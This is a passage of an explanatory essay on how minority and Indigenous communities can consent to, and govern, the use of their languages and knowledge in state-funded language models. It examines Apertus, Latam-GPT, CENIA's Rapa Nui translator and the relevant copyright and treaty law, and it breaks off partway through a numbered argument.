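# Consent and governance for minority and Indigenous communities in national AI models

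## National language models and the communities inside the nation

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large collection of text and uses them to answer questions, translate, summarise and write. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading ones. In the past few years, governments have begun to pay for their own models. Singapore funds SEA-LION, a family of models for the languages of Southeast Asia. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus, and the United Arab Emirates backs Falcon. Supporters of these projects want a model that can use the country's languages, reflects its laws and customs, and that no foreign company can switch off.

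Most countries contain more than one people. Switzerland has about 60,000 speakers of Romansh, Norway has the Sámi, and the United States recognises 575 Tribal Nations. When a state builds a model for the nation, people decide whose books and recordings to train it on and what counts as a good answer. Who inside the nation has the authority to make those decisions, and does a community have to agree before the state uses its language?

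A national model is a language model that a state or its public institutions build, commission or mainly fund to serve the nation. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts as "government" a ministry or agency, a state-backed research body, and a partnership with a private firm over which the state has enough leverage to put national aims first. The model can be built from scratch, but builders often take an open model, whose trained weights anyone can download, and train it further on national text, as Singapore did for later versions of SEA-LION. A ministry that only buys access to a commercial chatbot has not built a national model. Singapore and Switzerland do not require anyone to use their models. A Romansh speaker can choose not to use Apertus, Switzerland's model, but it has still been trained on Romansh text.

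### Why states build them

Several of Lu's co-authors helped build SEA-LION or Apertus, so the paper gives insiders' reasons for building a national model. A foreign vendor can raise its prices, alter the model or suspend the service. Data on foreign servers may come under foreign law. In an emergency, a government wants a system it can run alone. A domestic project also trains engineers and supports local industry. The reason that most affects communities is control over content. A model's answers frame history, identity and what counts as a reasonable view, and a state that owns the model can keep those answers in line with "local culture and national norms".

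That phrase implies one culture and one set of norms. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that many countries need different settings for different provinces. They also make a serious case for inclusion, arguing that a state-built model can serve minority languages that commercial firms neglect. But the Swiss project was prompted by a new public supercomputer with 11,000 advanced chips, and Singapore's by a wish for home-grown expertise at about the time ChatGPT appeared, not by the needs of minority languages. SEA-LION's builders did treat Khmer, Burmese and Lao as a core requirement, but these languages, though scarce on the web, are the majority languages of neighbouring states.

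National control of a model does not guarantee that it knows the country's language and culture well. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) compares ten models across six countries and reports cases in which a domestic model did significantly worse than foreign ones on its own country's language and culture. If a national model can miss the majority's culture, smaller groups have little reason to assume it understands theirs.

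### How builders make a model, and where a small language drops out

Most builders start by collecting web pages. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a large public collection that covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, only 203 of which have 10,000 documents or more. In 70 per cent of the combinations, over half the documents come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. Scripture is convenient because it exists in more than 2,000 languages, often under permissive licences, and its verses line up across translations. However, *Omnilingual MT* (2026) points out that it covers few subjects, often in old and formal language. The training data for a small language may therefore be largely translated scripture, with very little that its speakers composed themselves.

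Builders who use web text get permission from website owners, if they seek it at all. For *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) left out pages whose owners had blocked AI crawlers, even when the pages came from copies of the web made before the block, which is more than many builders do. But a community whose stories are on a missionary society's or a university's website cannot block crawlers from them itself.

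The next step is filtering, which starts with software guessing the language of each page. Many popular tools recognise no more than about 200 languages. According to *CommonLID* (2026), tools with wider coverage have usually learned the smallest languages from religious text alone, and at least one is biased towards religious text when it sorts the web. Such a tool may recognise a parish history but miss a teenager's blog post in the same language. Software also often labels text in a large language as a smaller, closely related one. The FineWeb2 team found that these errors sometimes made up more than 90 per cent of the text labelled as the smaller language. Builders then remove text that looks like noise, including unusual text. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) acknowledges that any such filter risks removing minority languages, but its test of the problem used program code,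 so the size of the loss for human languages remains uncertain.

In pre-training, the first stage of building the model itself, the model learns to predict text from the whole collection, so each language's share of that collection matters. The Apertus team gave about 40 per cent of its material to languages other than English, spread over 1,811 languages. The smallest languages can have tiny shares even in models built in their own countries. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (Gulla, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that Sámi makes up 0.155 per cent of the Norwegian portion of the latest collection it describes, up from zero.

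Post-training is later training on examples and judgements that shapes how the model answers, and it covers far fewer languages than the earlier training. Apertus had post-training material in 149 languages, which leaves well over a thousand that were in its earlier training data but that it was not directly trained to converse in. Romansh was relatively well represented, with about 46,000 examples in six written varieties, roughly one per cent of the instruction set. Most of these examples concern translation or telling the varieties apart.

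Developers also need to test a model in each language, but good tests may not exist. SEA-LION's builders found none for Lao or Khmer and had to write their own. Without a test, a failure may go unnoticed until a speaker runs into it. Gray, Satterfield and colleagues (2026) recount in *Avoiding the next digital divide* how a fluent Navajo speaker tried ChatGPT and got confident-sounding words and phrases that do not exist in Navajo.

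The last step is release. Some builders keep a model on their own servers. Others, including the Apertus team, publish the model's weights (the numbers set during training) so that anyone can copy, run and alter it. Nobody can recall those copies, so a community's refusal has the most force before release.

### Training on a community's data and tuning toward its values

These steps involve training a model on a community's language and knowledge and, as a separate act, value-tuning it. Value-tuning is the part of post-training that determines which answers count as good, proper or acceptable.

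A Scottish Gaelic speech recogniser shows the first act without the second. Klejch, Lamb and Bell (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Building ASR Models for Low-Resource Languages*, trained it on 395 hours of Gaelic, including traditional narratives, teaching videos and radio talk shows. The system turns speech into text, with a final error rate of 12.8 per cent of words. It gives no opinions, so there was no stage at which anyone had to rule on what a proper Gaelic answer would be. (The builders did standardise the accents in the transcripts, a small ruling on proper Gaelic spelling.)

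Apertus is the nearest case of value-tuning with hardly any community data. Its builders drew up a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles, based on constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and multilingualism. They selected about 73,000 prompts that they judged controversial, and another model scored candidate answers against the charter. Llama and Qwen, which are American and Chinese models, wrote many of those answers. The team had also identified a special collection of Swiss texts but did not use it in pre-training. Ordinary Swiss web pages were included, but the Swiss values came from the charter and hardly at all from Swiss texts.

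The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter, and among those who took a position, average agreement with the articles was 97.3 per cent. That is fair evidence that the articles are uncontroversial in Switzerland as a whole. But it does not show what the country's smallest language group thinks, because a representative sample of 163 would include about one Romansh speaker.

Training and value-tuning raise different objections. People may object to training that uses recordings taken from their grandparents, even if the model never produces a sentence about their community. Even if none of their texts were used, they may object to value-tuning because it shapes the account of their beliefs that strangers get from the model. Permission for one therefore does not cover the other. A radio archive may be able to license its tapes, but that does not entitle it to decide what counts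 as a respectful answer about a burial rite.

### Indigenous peoples and national minorities

How much say a community can claim depends partly on how the law classifies it. An Indigenous people has historical continuity from before the present state, and international law recognises its right to self-determination. *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026), a paper on technology research and missing Indigenous relatives, summarises that right in the 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples as the freedom to determine political status and to pursue economic, social and cultural development. The declaration is not a treaty, but it supports the demand for free, prior and informed consent, which a people gives through its own institutions.

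A national minority is a linguistic, ethnic or religious group whose members have minority rights but usually no recognised right of self-determination as a people. The main treaty provision, Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, protects the right of "persons belonging to" minorities to use their language and enjoy their culture with other members of the group, so individuals hold the right. An Indigenous people can argue that the decision about a national model belongs to it, while members of a minority have a stronger case if they argue that the state must serve them as well as it serves others and consult them before deciding.

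Many groups are hard to classify as either minority or Indigenous. Sweden treats the Sámi as both an Indigenous people and a national minority, and their homeland crosses four states. Romansh and Irish have few speakers, but Switzerland recognises Romansh as a national language and Ireland has made Irish an official one. The Saramaka of Suriname descend from Africans who escaped slavery, so their ancestors arrived after colonisation began, but the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in 2007 that they are a tribal people with land rights comparable to those of Indigenous peoples. A consent rule based only on these labels will give odd results for all of them.

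### A state's sovereignty and a people's

Governments often justify national models with the phrase "AI sovereignty". Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025), a commentary on a regional model that Chile coordinates, uses "sovereign AI" to mean the capacity of a country or region to control its AI systems in line with its own interests, norms, culture and security. Under this definition, the party claiming sovereignty is a state or a group of states.

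Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, distinguish four senses of "sovereignty", which they take from the political scientist Stephen Krasner. The first three are a state's control over what crosses its borders, its exclusion of outsiders from its decisions, and its recognition by other states. The fourth, domestic sovereignty, concerns how authority is organised inside the country, and Yew and colleagues place the Indigenous nations of Canada in this category. Since 1998 those nations have asserted ownership, control, access and possession of their data against the federal government's claims of authority. In the United States, Gray and colleagues use the term "Tribal Digital Sovereignty" for a Tribal Nation's authority over how others collect, store, use and share its data and digital resources. When a state invokes AI sovereignty to keep foreign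 firms at a distance, a people inside it may want to keep the state at a distance too.

GPT-4, an American model, described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan. This contradicts Seoul's position, and Yew and colleagues report that it spurred Korean work on sovereign models. If a nation may object when an outsider's model gives the wrong account of its land, then an Indigenous nation can make the same objection to how the state's model describes a treaty or a conquest. The state has a partial reply, since it answers to voters, including Indigenous voters, and OpenAI does not, but a small people can lose every vote on the matter.

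Yew and colleagues mainly criticize the companies that sell "sovereign" chips, clouds and models to governments, businesses and communities. Promises of sovereignty to one buyer can conflict with promises to another. The companies' marketing also appeals to language preservation, a value central to Indigenous sovereignty, but leaves open who will control the result. Yew and colleagues draw mostly on company publications and the history of oil concessions, so their evidence is stronger on how companies use the word "sovereign" than on what any community has gained or lost.

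*Sovereign AI* (2025) divides state sovereignty over AI into data, compute, models and norms. A people with no data centre can still contest data and norms, which correspond closely to training a model and tuning its values. However, Tran (2026) warns in *Who Can Change Course?* that national repositories can exclude minority knowledge and that formal consent may bring little influence over what developers later do with a model.

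### When one archive holds most of the language

Text in small languages comes from a few holders, so one holder's refusal can matter more to a model than it would in English, where text comes from millions of websites. All the training text in *Towards a More Inclusive AI* (2024), a Sámi project, came from two public sources, the language-technology group Giellatekno and one journal. *Small Languages, Big Models* (2024) also used the Giellatekno collection, along with a crawl of Sámi websites. Norway's National Library has digitised about 650,000 books, of which some 3,000 count as Sámi, according to *Comparative analysis of optical character recognition methods for Sámi texts* (2025). Most of the Sámi holdings are in Northern Sámi; Skolt and Inari Sámi have fewer than 20 books between them. A programme can therefore report that it covers "Sámi" while containing almost no text in several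 Sámi languages.

Broadcasters often hold the speech data. *Fotheidil* (2025), an Irish transcription system, used 3,230 hours from four programmes on one station, Raidió na Gaeltachta, compared with about 260 hours of transcribed spontaneous speech. Nearly three quarters of the 395 Gaelic hours used to train Klejch and colleagues' recogniser came from the BBC: 108 from a single radio programme and 184 from *An Là*, the Gaelic television news on BBC Alba.

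This concentration gives an archivist or a rights department a power that no English-language publisher has. One person can decide whether to put a language into a national model or keep most of it out, and that person may not represent anyone who speaks it. Communities that govern the main archive of their language can use the same concentration to control most of the available material, but many do not govern theirs. In 1890 a visiting researcher recorded the language of the Passamaquoddy Tribe, and the recording ended up in a museum. The Tribe did not regain access until the 1980s.

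## How national programmes have handled minority languages

A community that wants to judge a national model needs to know whether its language is in the model, where the builders got the text, whom they asked, and how well the model works in that language. Builders tend to document whom they asked least thoroughly. For Latam-GPT, which Chile launched on 10 February 2026, there have been contradictory answers even about which languages are in the model.

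### Which languages Latam-GPT supports

Latam-GPT has 70 billion parameters. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) led the project, which involved 15 countries, according to *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (Rivero, 2026). CENIA contributed about $300,000 and CAF, the region's development bank, about $250,000. The team further trained Llama 3.1, an open model from the American company Meta, on Latin American text. Latam-GPT serves a region rather than a single nation, but public institutions paid for most of it and gave it the usual aims of a national model.

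Early accounts said that Latam-GPT included Indigenous languages. IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) named Mapuche, Rapanui, Guaraní, Nahuatl and Quechua, and Brookings described a training corpus that included Indigenous languages. Both appeared months before the launch, and Brookings gave the model about 50 billion parameters, so neither could have been describing the finished product. At the launch, AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026) reported that CENIA had trained the model mainly on Spanish and Portuguese and planned to add Indigenous material later. Marca Chile's *Latin America now has its first artificial intelligence model* (2026), from the country's own promotional site, also described Indigenous languages as a future addition.

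In its model card (2026), the LatamGPT team lists Spanish, Portuguese and English as the supported languages and warns that it has not optimised the model for any others. The card also lists Indigenous peoples among the subjects covered by the training data, alongside gastronomy, mythology and sports, which may explain the confusion about whether the model supports Indigenous languages. A history of the Mapuche written in Spanish, for example, adds Indigenous content to a corpus but no text in Mapudungun, the Mapuche language.

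The roughly 297 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of regional data may include some Indigenous-language text, since nothing in the card rules it out. The team promised a data catalogue that should show how much, but did not release it with the model. The safest conclusion is that CENIA did not build version 1.0 to work in any Indigenous language, and that the amount of such text in its training data is unknown.

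### Whose permission CENIA had

Alexandra García, a project specialist at CENIA, told The World (*An AI that speaks the languages of Latin America*, 2025) that the project uses all its data with explicit permission. This is a much stricter rule than most builders follow. The article lists Indigenous communities among the data sources, along with universities, libraries and newsrooms.

It can only apply to the text that CENIA added, though. In *LatamGPT*, a set of slides on the project, team member Florez (2026) gives 15.6 trillion tokens for the Llama model and 300 billion for the regional training on top of it. The regional text is therefore about two per cent of the finished model's training data. Latam-GPT also learned from any Quechua or Guaraní text that Meta had already collected, and CENIA could not ask permission for that text.

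García also did not say which Indigenous communities gave permission, who signed for them or what uses they had in mind. More than 75 institutions supplied data, and The World mentions oral histories, documented on paper, among the training material. If a university contributes Aymara oral histories, it may hold the copyright and be able to grant a valid licence without the storytellers' families ever hearing about it. No public record shows an agreement between CENIA and an Indigenous people over Latam-GPT. Such agreements may exist, and a community can have good reasons to keep one private. But until the team publishes its catalogue, outsiders cannot verify its claim that its suppliers agreed.

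bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that the Latam-GPT team filled gaps in the available information with private sources and synthetic data (text generated by software). It is not known which gaps these were. If any concerned Indigenous cultures, generated text took the place of material from the people themselves, and the question of asking them would not have come up.

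Money probably matters here too. Florez puts the cost of the continued training at about $360,000. That leaves about $190,000 of the $550,000 budget for everything else, in a project that drew on 20 Latin American countries. This is a rough guide, because partner institutions also contributed resources. Consulting even a handful of Indigenous peoples through their own institutions, with travel and interpreters, could have used up all of the remainder. CENIA's general manager seems realistic about this. According to Brookings, he expects meaningful representation of the region's full diversity to take at least a decade.

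### What the regional training achieved

The Latam-GPT team released the model's weights on 1 June 2026 without any test results. Vladimir Araujo, a language-model researcher who knows some of the builders, ran his own tests in *Local Knowledge at a Price* (2026), comparing Latam-GPT with the Llama model it started from. On a reasoning test in Spanish, Latam-GPT scored 45.8 per cent and Llama 61.5 per cent. On school mathematics, Latam-GPT scored 78.8 per cent and Llama 88.8 per cent. Further training can overwrite some of what a model learned earlier, and it appears to have done so here.

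Latam-GPT's gain over Llama was in local knowledge. CENIA wrote 104,847 questions about Latin American food, wildlife, places, traditions and public figures, and another AI model judged whether each answer matched the reference answer. Latam-GPT got 39.5 per cent right and Llama 37.6 per cent. Two newer models less than half Latam-GPT's size, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, got 31.3 and 27.1 per cent, although both did far better than Latam-GPT on the reasoning test.

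A gain of two points is real but small, and the test comes from the same project. The size matters because the argument that states should include minority knowledge first and settle consent later depends on a large benefit. Araujo did not test any Indigenous language, so Aymara speakers still don't know what Latam-GPT can do in Aymara. Araujo also suggests that the corpus and the questions may outlast the model, since anyone can use them to improve a newer one. The model that a community agreed to contribute text to may therefore be only the first of many to use that text.

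### How islanders and engineers made the Rapa Nui translator

CENIA's most careful work with an Indigenous language is a project separate from Latam-GPT, a translator for Rapa Nui, the language of Easter Island. About 8,000 people lived on the island at the 2017 census, and some 40 per cent of them were Rapa Nui, according to Nationalia's *Rapa Nui people strive to save language from extinction*. Parents are no longer passing the language on to their children. In 2004 islanders founded a Rapa Nui Language Academy, which became CENIA's main partner.

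*From Rapa Nui to South America* (2025), an account by the project's funder, the Internet Society Foundation, describes how CENIA began in 2023 by extending a large open-source translation engine and then developed a specialised online translator. An applied anthropology group from a Chilean university worked alongside the engineers. They showed the translator to native speakers and learners, and used their comments to improve it. The partners also presented the project to CODEIPA, the island's development commission, and taught people to use the translator on Rapa Nui Language Day.

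Freddy Vilches, a Chilean scholar who works with CENIA, says in Lewis & Clark College's *Scholar Helps Build a ChatGPT for Latin America* that local linguists and elders helped document how the language had changed. He says the goal is for communities to take ownership of the projects and design their own learning tools.

The best evidence that this was a partnership comes from Jackeline Rapu, the Academy's president. She told the Foundation that the two sides had worked together for two years and wanted to continue, and that teachers and public officials could use the translator to bring the language into daily life. Context's *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region* reports that she values the translator as a digital repository that helps young people reconnect with Rapa Nui. Her support carries more weight than a builder's assurance because she leads an institution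 that islanders set up for the language.

Her support for the result does not show how the islanders decided to take part. None of these accounts describes a formal agreement before the work began, identifies who holds the texts and recordings now, or makes clear whether the Academy could stop a later use. CENIA released the source code under an open licence, but the terms for the language data remain unclear. There are no accuracy figures either, so it is hard to know how far a teacher can rely on a translation. The Academy is an authority on the language, but that does not necessarily mean it can decide for the Rapa Nui people.

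CENIA, which is responsible for both the translator and Latam-GPT, is quite likely to reuse the Rapa Nui material. It intends to add Indigenous languages to Latam-GPT, and the material would be an obvious source. But the islanders helped to make a translator for classrooms and public offices, while Latam-GPT is a general model that companies can adapt. AFP reports that a Chilean firm plans to use it for customer service at airlines and retailers. The islanders' agreement to the translator does not cover such uses, so CENIA would need to ask them again.

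CENIA also built a translator for Mapudungun, but there is less evidence of partnership in that project. The Foundation mentions Mapuche communities and work with Indigenous institutions but names no Mapuche body with a role like the Academy's. Mapuche people live in many communities across southern Chile and Argentina, so there may have been no single institution to approach.

### India's tools for tribal languages

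India has also developed separate tools for some of its smaller languages. In September 2025 four technical institutes launched Adi Vaani, a set of tools for Santali, Mundari and Bhili, languages of communities that India calls tribal. IC Magazine reports that Adi Vaani translates, reads text aloud and turns printed pages into digital text. The magazine also describes an app that translates between Hindi, English and Gondi, which has nearly three million speakers but is not on India's official schedule of languages. BharatGPT, a model that Context describes as backed by India's science department, supports more than 14 regional languages.

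The case for including tribal languages quickly is strong here. A lengthy consent process would delay a machine translator that could help a mother who cannot follow a nurse's instructions in Hindi. The builders say their purposes include access to health care, schooling and public services.

IC Magazine counts Adi Vaani among Indigenous-led projects, but the builders it names are technical institutes. It does not report who supplied the sentences and recordings, whether any tribal council or assembly agreed, or how often the tools make mistakes. These gaps do not mean that nobody sought consent. Building a translator for a language with little written text normally requires speakers to record sentences and check results, and those speakers would have known what they were doing. But speakers can each agree to paid work without anyone asking the community, and the available record does not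 show whether anyone asked it.

### Apertus and silence as permission

Switzerland included Romansh in its national model, Apertus. Little of the model's Romansh post-training covered conversation, so it is probably better at translating the language than at discussing a subject in it.

Apertus and Latam-GPT also treat permission in opposite ways. CENIA's stated rule for Latam-GPT is to use a text only if its holder agrees, whereas the Apertus team assumes website owners agree unless they opt out. The Apertus team also applied owners' blocks on AI crawlers to text collected before the blocks were added. This particularly helps small institutions, such as a village museum or a local paper, which may take years to learn that AI crawlers exist. It doesn't help those that added a block after the team had assembled the data.

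The opt-out also applies website by website, so a Romansh publisher can remove only its own pages. The rule gives Romansh speakers no way to decide as a group, so if most of them wanted their language kept out, they would have to persuade every site owner separately, including the cantonal offices and churches that publish in Romansh.

Respecting website blocks is easier to verify than what CENIA promises, because the blocks are visible and outsiders can check whether the builders followed them. CENIA promises more, but outsiders have no way yet to check whether it kept its promise.

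### Spain's co-official languages

Spain's government funds ALIA, a family of models that covers Basque, Catalan and Galician as well as Spanish. Researchers had already adapted foreign models to Basque and Galician. Etxaniz and colleagues (2024), in *Latxa*, trained Meta's Llama 2 further on Basque, in three sizes of up to 70 billion parameters. They included 500,000 English documents in the training data to preserve the model's existing abilities. *Open Generative Large Language Models for Galician* (2024) found that Galician had no large generative model before then, and describes further training of an existing model as the common strategy for languages with little text.

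Building on an existing model such as Llama saves developers working in a small language a great deal of money, but they inherit data whose origin they cannot explain. According to the Galician paper, 89.7 per cent of Llama's training text was in English and roughly 9 per cent was in unknown languages. Etxaniz and colleagues could choose which Basque sources to add, but could not say how much Basque text the model had already been trained on or whose it was.

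Latxa and the Galician work came before ALIA and do not show how ALIA's builders got their text or whom they asked. Unlike most Indigenous languages of the Americas, Basque, Catalan and Galician have elected regional governments that treat them as official, so a national builder would at least know whom to contact. The three languages also have far more text online, which seems to make a large difference to how well a model works in them.

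### How models performed in seven Indigenous languages

*The Performance of Artificial Intelligence in the Use of Indigenous American Languages* (Lucas, Burgueño and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, measured that difference. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 and Phi-3 on Quechua, Guaraní, Aymara, Nahuatl, K'iche', Mapuche and Tupi-Guarani, with Catalan and Basque for comparison. None of these is a national model, but Llama 3 is closely related to the model on which Latam-GPT is built.

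Each model wrote an article, helped with an email and summarised a document, once from a brief instruction and once from a detailed one. This gave 30 answers per language, a small sample. Evaluators marked each answer from 0 to 10 on how well it was expressed, whether it showed an understanding of the task and whether it reflected the culture. They fixed Spanish at 10 as the reference.

Only 54 per cent of the answers in Indigenous languages appeared to be correct. In 35 per cent, the model replied in another language, Spanish about as often as English. In the other 11 per cent, it mixed languages or repeated itself in a loop. On average, the answers were 28 per cent as long as the Spanish ones.

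| Language | Speakers | Wikipedia articles | Average, all five models | Three proprietary models | Two open-weights models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua | 7.0 million | 24,073 | 3.72 | 4.35 | 2.78 |
| Nahuatl | 1.8 million | 4,312 | 3.42 | 4.89 | 1.22 |
| Guaraní | 6.5 million | 5,828 | 2.77 | 3.35 | 1.89 |
| Aymara | 1.9 million | 5,186 | 2.53 | 3.05 | 1.75 |
| K'iche' | 1.1 million | 0 | 1.25 | 1.85 | 0.35 |
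| Basque | 0.75 million | 448,156 | 6.92 | 8.66 | 4.32 |
| Catalan | 10.0 million | 764,108 | 8.58 | 9.56 | 7.11 |

The last column matters most for national programmes, because a government that cannot afford to train a model from scratch will build on an open-weights one. In 2024, open-weights models scored lower than the others in Indigenous languages. All five models have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so the scores are out of date. The ranking of the languages may still hold if it still depends on how much text is available in each.

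There are other reasons to treat the figures as approximate. Lucas and colleagues used machine translation to write the prompts. K'iche', Mapuche and Tupi-Guarani had no working web translator, so for these they used whichever language model seemed to translate best. They thank interpreters of five of the languages, but none of K'iche' or Tupi-Guarani. K'iche's very low score may therefore partly reflect prompts that a K'iche' speaker would not have understood either. Mapuche and Tupi-Guarani are missing from the main score tables. The study's headline scores, 2.4 for expression and 2.3 for comprehension, are lower than the averages for the five languages in the tables, about 2.9 and 2.8, which would fit if the two missing languages scored around 1. Microsoft, which makes Phi-3, sponsored the study, but Phi-3 is in the weaker group, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

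The number of speakers explains little about how well models perform in a language. Quechua has about nine times as many speakers as Basque, but Basque has about 19 times as many Wikipedia articles and a much higher performance score. Lucas and colleagues found an 84 per cent correlation between the amount of available text and performance, but they had only eight languages, including Spanish, whose score was fixed at 10. Quechua speakers do write online, with 7.2 million posts a year on the social network X against 2.9 million from Basque speakers. A builder who wants more Quechua text will be tempted to use those posts, which people wrote to talk to their friends, not to train models.

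If more text does improve performance, a people that keeps its recordings out of a model can expect the model to work less well in its language. Its poorest members could be harmed most, because they may have no other source of advice in that language. This is the best argument for including a community's text without waiting for consent. It does not give builders the right to take the text, but communities that refuse will have to consider it.

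The cultural scores raise a harder problem. When asked in Quechua how the world was created, models referred to Pachamama, the earth mother, or to the gods of sun, rain and thunder. Lucas and colleagues count this as a bias, on the grounds that a modern user wants objective information. Some Quechua speakers would agree and find it patronising to get a myth in answer to a question about geology. Others might think the myth a better answer than the one the model gives in Spanish. Neither machine scoring nor a consultancy in Madrid can settle this disagreement.

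### Four patterns

The programmes seem to handle minority languages in four ways, and a single institution can be responsible for more than one.

Some minority languages are not supported. Latam-GPT does not support Aymara, for example, so Aymara speakers have to use it in Spanish. The model may still contain information about the Aymara, since its corpus covers Indigenous peoples. Such a model can describe a people to everyone else while being of little use to those who speak only their own language. A community that sees its language has been left out may not realise that the model could still describe its people, and that it could object to this.

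Other minority languages are included without anyone asking their speakers as a group. This is true of the Romansh web text in Apertus, because the builders' opt-out rule dealt with site owners. It is also true of any Indigenous text that Latam-GPT inherited from Llama. An opt-out that builders respect is not the same as asking speakers, but it is better than no opt-out.

Rapa Nui is the clearest case of partnership, but conditions there were favourable. The community was a few thousand people on one island, it already had a language academy, and islanders wanted the tool, which had a narrow purpose. Quechua has seven million speakers in several countries, so CENIA could not repeat the Rapa Nui process by working with one academy president for two years, and it would need far more money to try.

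A few communities run the work themselves. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, built its own speech recogniser, but none of the state programmes described here is run by a community. Norway's National Library, which uses a collective licence with rights holders, does not fit neatly into any of the four groups. Adi Vaani and ALIA cannot be classified yet, because only published agreements or testimony from the communities would show whether their builders worked closely with speakers or hardly at all.

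## What belongs to a community: language, texts, recordings and knowledge

When a builder reports that a community agreed to share "its data", the agreement could cover several different things. Suppose an elder records, in her own language, how her family prepares a medicinal plant. The recording is a sample of the language's words and grammar. It is also a performance in which someone can hold copyright. It passes on traditional knowledge of the plant and reveals personal details about the elder and her relatives. A researcher who collects a hundred such recordings can publish statistics about the group, such as how many people in the district still know the remedy. The law treats each of these differently and often protects someone other than the community.

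### What existing law protects

Copyright covers particular works, such as a dictionary or a poem, but not a language as a system of words and rules, so anyone may reuse the individual words in those works. UNESCO's 2003 convention on intangible heritage includes oral traditions and the language that carries them. It asks states to safeguard this heritage with the communities' participation, but gives a community no power to stop someone using its language. Some communities want data sovereignty to fill this gap. In *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026), the project's Inuit partners in Arctic Canada counted language as part of data sovereignty. They also wanted proper credit for new words, for instance when an elder coins a term in Inuinnaqtun, an endangered Inuit dialect.

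Copyright covers particular texts and recordings, but it usually belongs to whoever wrote the text down or made the recording. Many countries now give performers some rights, but most old recordings were made before those rules existed. Once the copyright runs out, anyone may use the work. In 1899 Horace Watson recorded Fanny Cochrane Smith, one of the last fluent speakers of a Tasmanian language. According to Global Voices' *The Internet Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Revitalizing Tasmania's Aboriginal Language* (2017), this is the only documented audio recording of any of the island's original languages. Copyright gives Smith's descendants no say over a model trained on the recording.

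Dictionaries raise a similar problem. According to the Arts Law Centre of Australia, a dictionary of an Indigenous language gets copyright in Australia if it is original and its makers put enough labour, skill and judgement into it. A linguist who spends years arranging the entries can meet this test more easily than the speakers who supplied the words. But linguists do contribute real work. Language Hat's *Crackpots and Language Preservation* describes how Frank Siebert, an outsider, spent half a century on a Penobscot dictionary of nearly 15,000 entries. He once corrected an elder's pronunciation in front of a large group, but a Penobscot woman named Dana said that without the dictionary "we wouldn't have anything".

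Copyright law also has exceptions that help model builders. In the European Union, anyone may copy lawfully accessible text for data mining unless the rights holder opts out, and the rights holder is often a publisher or an archive.

In 1998 an Australian court came fairly close to giving a community rights of its own. A textile company had copied a painting by John Bulun Bulun, an artist of the Ganalbingu people, onto fabric. The judge refused to make the clan an owner of the painting but, according to AustLII's *Copyright and other protections*, found that a clan could sue over misuse of a work containing its ritual knowledge if the copyright owner failed or refused to. That reasoning depended on the artist's duties to his own clan, so it offers communities little help when an outside collector holds the copyright.

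Traditional knowledge and cultural expressions, such as healing methods, designs and songs, are usually too old for copyright and have no single author. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises a right to control them, but it does not by itself bind companies. The law of confidence can protect secrets. In 1976 an Australian court stopped a book from being sold in the Northern Territory because it revealed religious secrets that Aboriginal men had told an anthropologist in confidence. The law of confidence is much less useful for knowledge that researchers have already published. Azin and colleagues gathered 417 public documents on the Canadian Arctic, about 31,000 pages, and their software found more than 100,000 mentions of communities, knowledge holders, organisations and places. Many mentions are only names, but a model builder can download the same documents.

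Personal data about members has better protection, because privacy law in many countries gives people rights over information that identifies them. But European data protection law does not cover the dead, who include most of the speakers in old archives. Removing names also works badly in small groups. South Sámi, a language of Norway and Sweden, has roughly 300 to 500 speakers (Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues, *The Ethical Question*, 2024). A South Sámi midwife's neighbours would recognise her in a story even if it left out her name. Privacy rights also belong to each person separately, so one cousin may agree to publish a family history that embarrasses the others.

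Statistics about the group have the least protection. Privacy law generally does not apply when nobody can identify an individual from the figures. But a figure for alcoholism or suicide can hurt every member of a people if a model repeats it whenever someone asks about that people. The data principles of Canada's First Nations, which grew out of a health survey, treat information about the group as its collective property.

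### The 2024 WIPO treaty

In May 2024 the member states of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, adopted a treaty on genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge. It is the first WIPO treaty with provisions specifically for Indigenous peoples.

Under the treaty, a patent applicant whose invention depends on a genetic resource, such as a plant with a medicinal compound, must disclose which country the resource came from. If the invention is based on traditional knowledge associated with such a resource, the applicant must name the Indigenous people or local community that provided the knowledge. An applicant who does not know must declare that. Patent offices need not check whether the disclosure is true, and a state may not revoke a patent merely because the applicant failed to disclose, unless there was fraudulent intent.

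A company can train a model on a people's recordings without applying for a patent, so training does not trigger the treaty's disclosure duty. The treaty also covers only knowledge associated with a genetic resource, which leaves out language, songs and stories. Even where it applies, it requires only disclosure and gives the people no right to refuse. It might matter later, if a company used a model to find a promising remedy and then applied for a patent. But it is rarely possible to tell from a model's output where the information came from, and the company could truthfully declare that it didn't know. WIPO's members have discussed broader protection for traditional knowledge and cultural expressions since the early 2000s, and those talks are more relevant to model training.

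### An argument for authority over a language

Since copyright does not cover a language, a people that wants a say over its language needs another argument. Mapuche leaders gave one in August 2005, when they wrote to Bill Gates about a plan by Microsoft and the Chilean government to translate Windows into Mapudungun. The letter, by Huilcaman, Antilao and colleagues (2005), *Mapuche letter to Bill Gates (Microsoft)*, describes the Mapuche as the main custodian of their cultural heritage. The linguist Speas (2013), in *Language Ownership and Language Ideologies*, interprets such claims as mainly about responsibility and relationships, and less about legal property. Put together, their reasoning goes roughly like this:

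1. A people with a right to self-determination may govern the things that its common life depends on.
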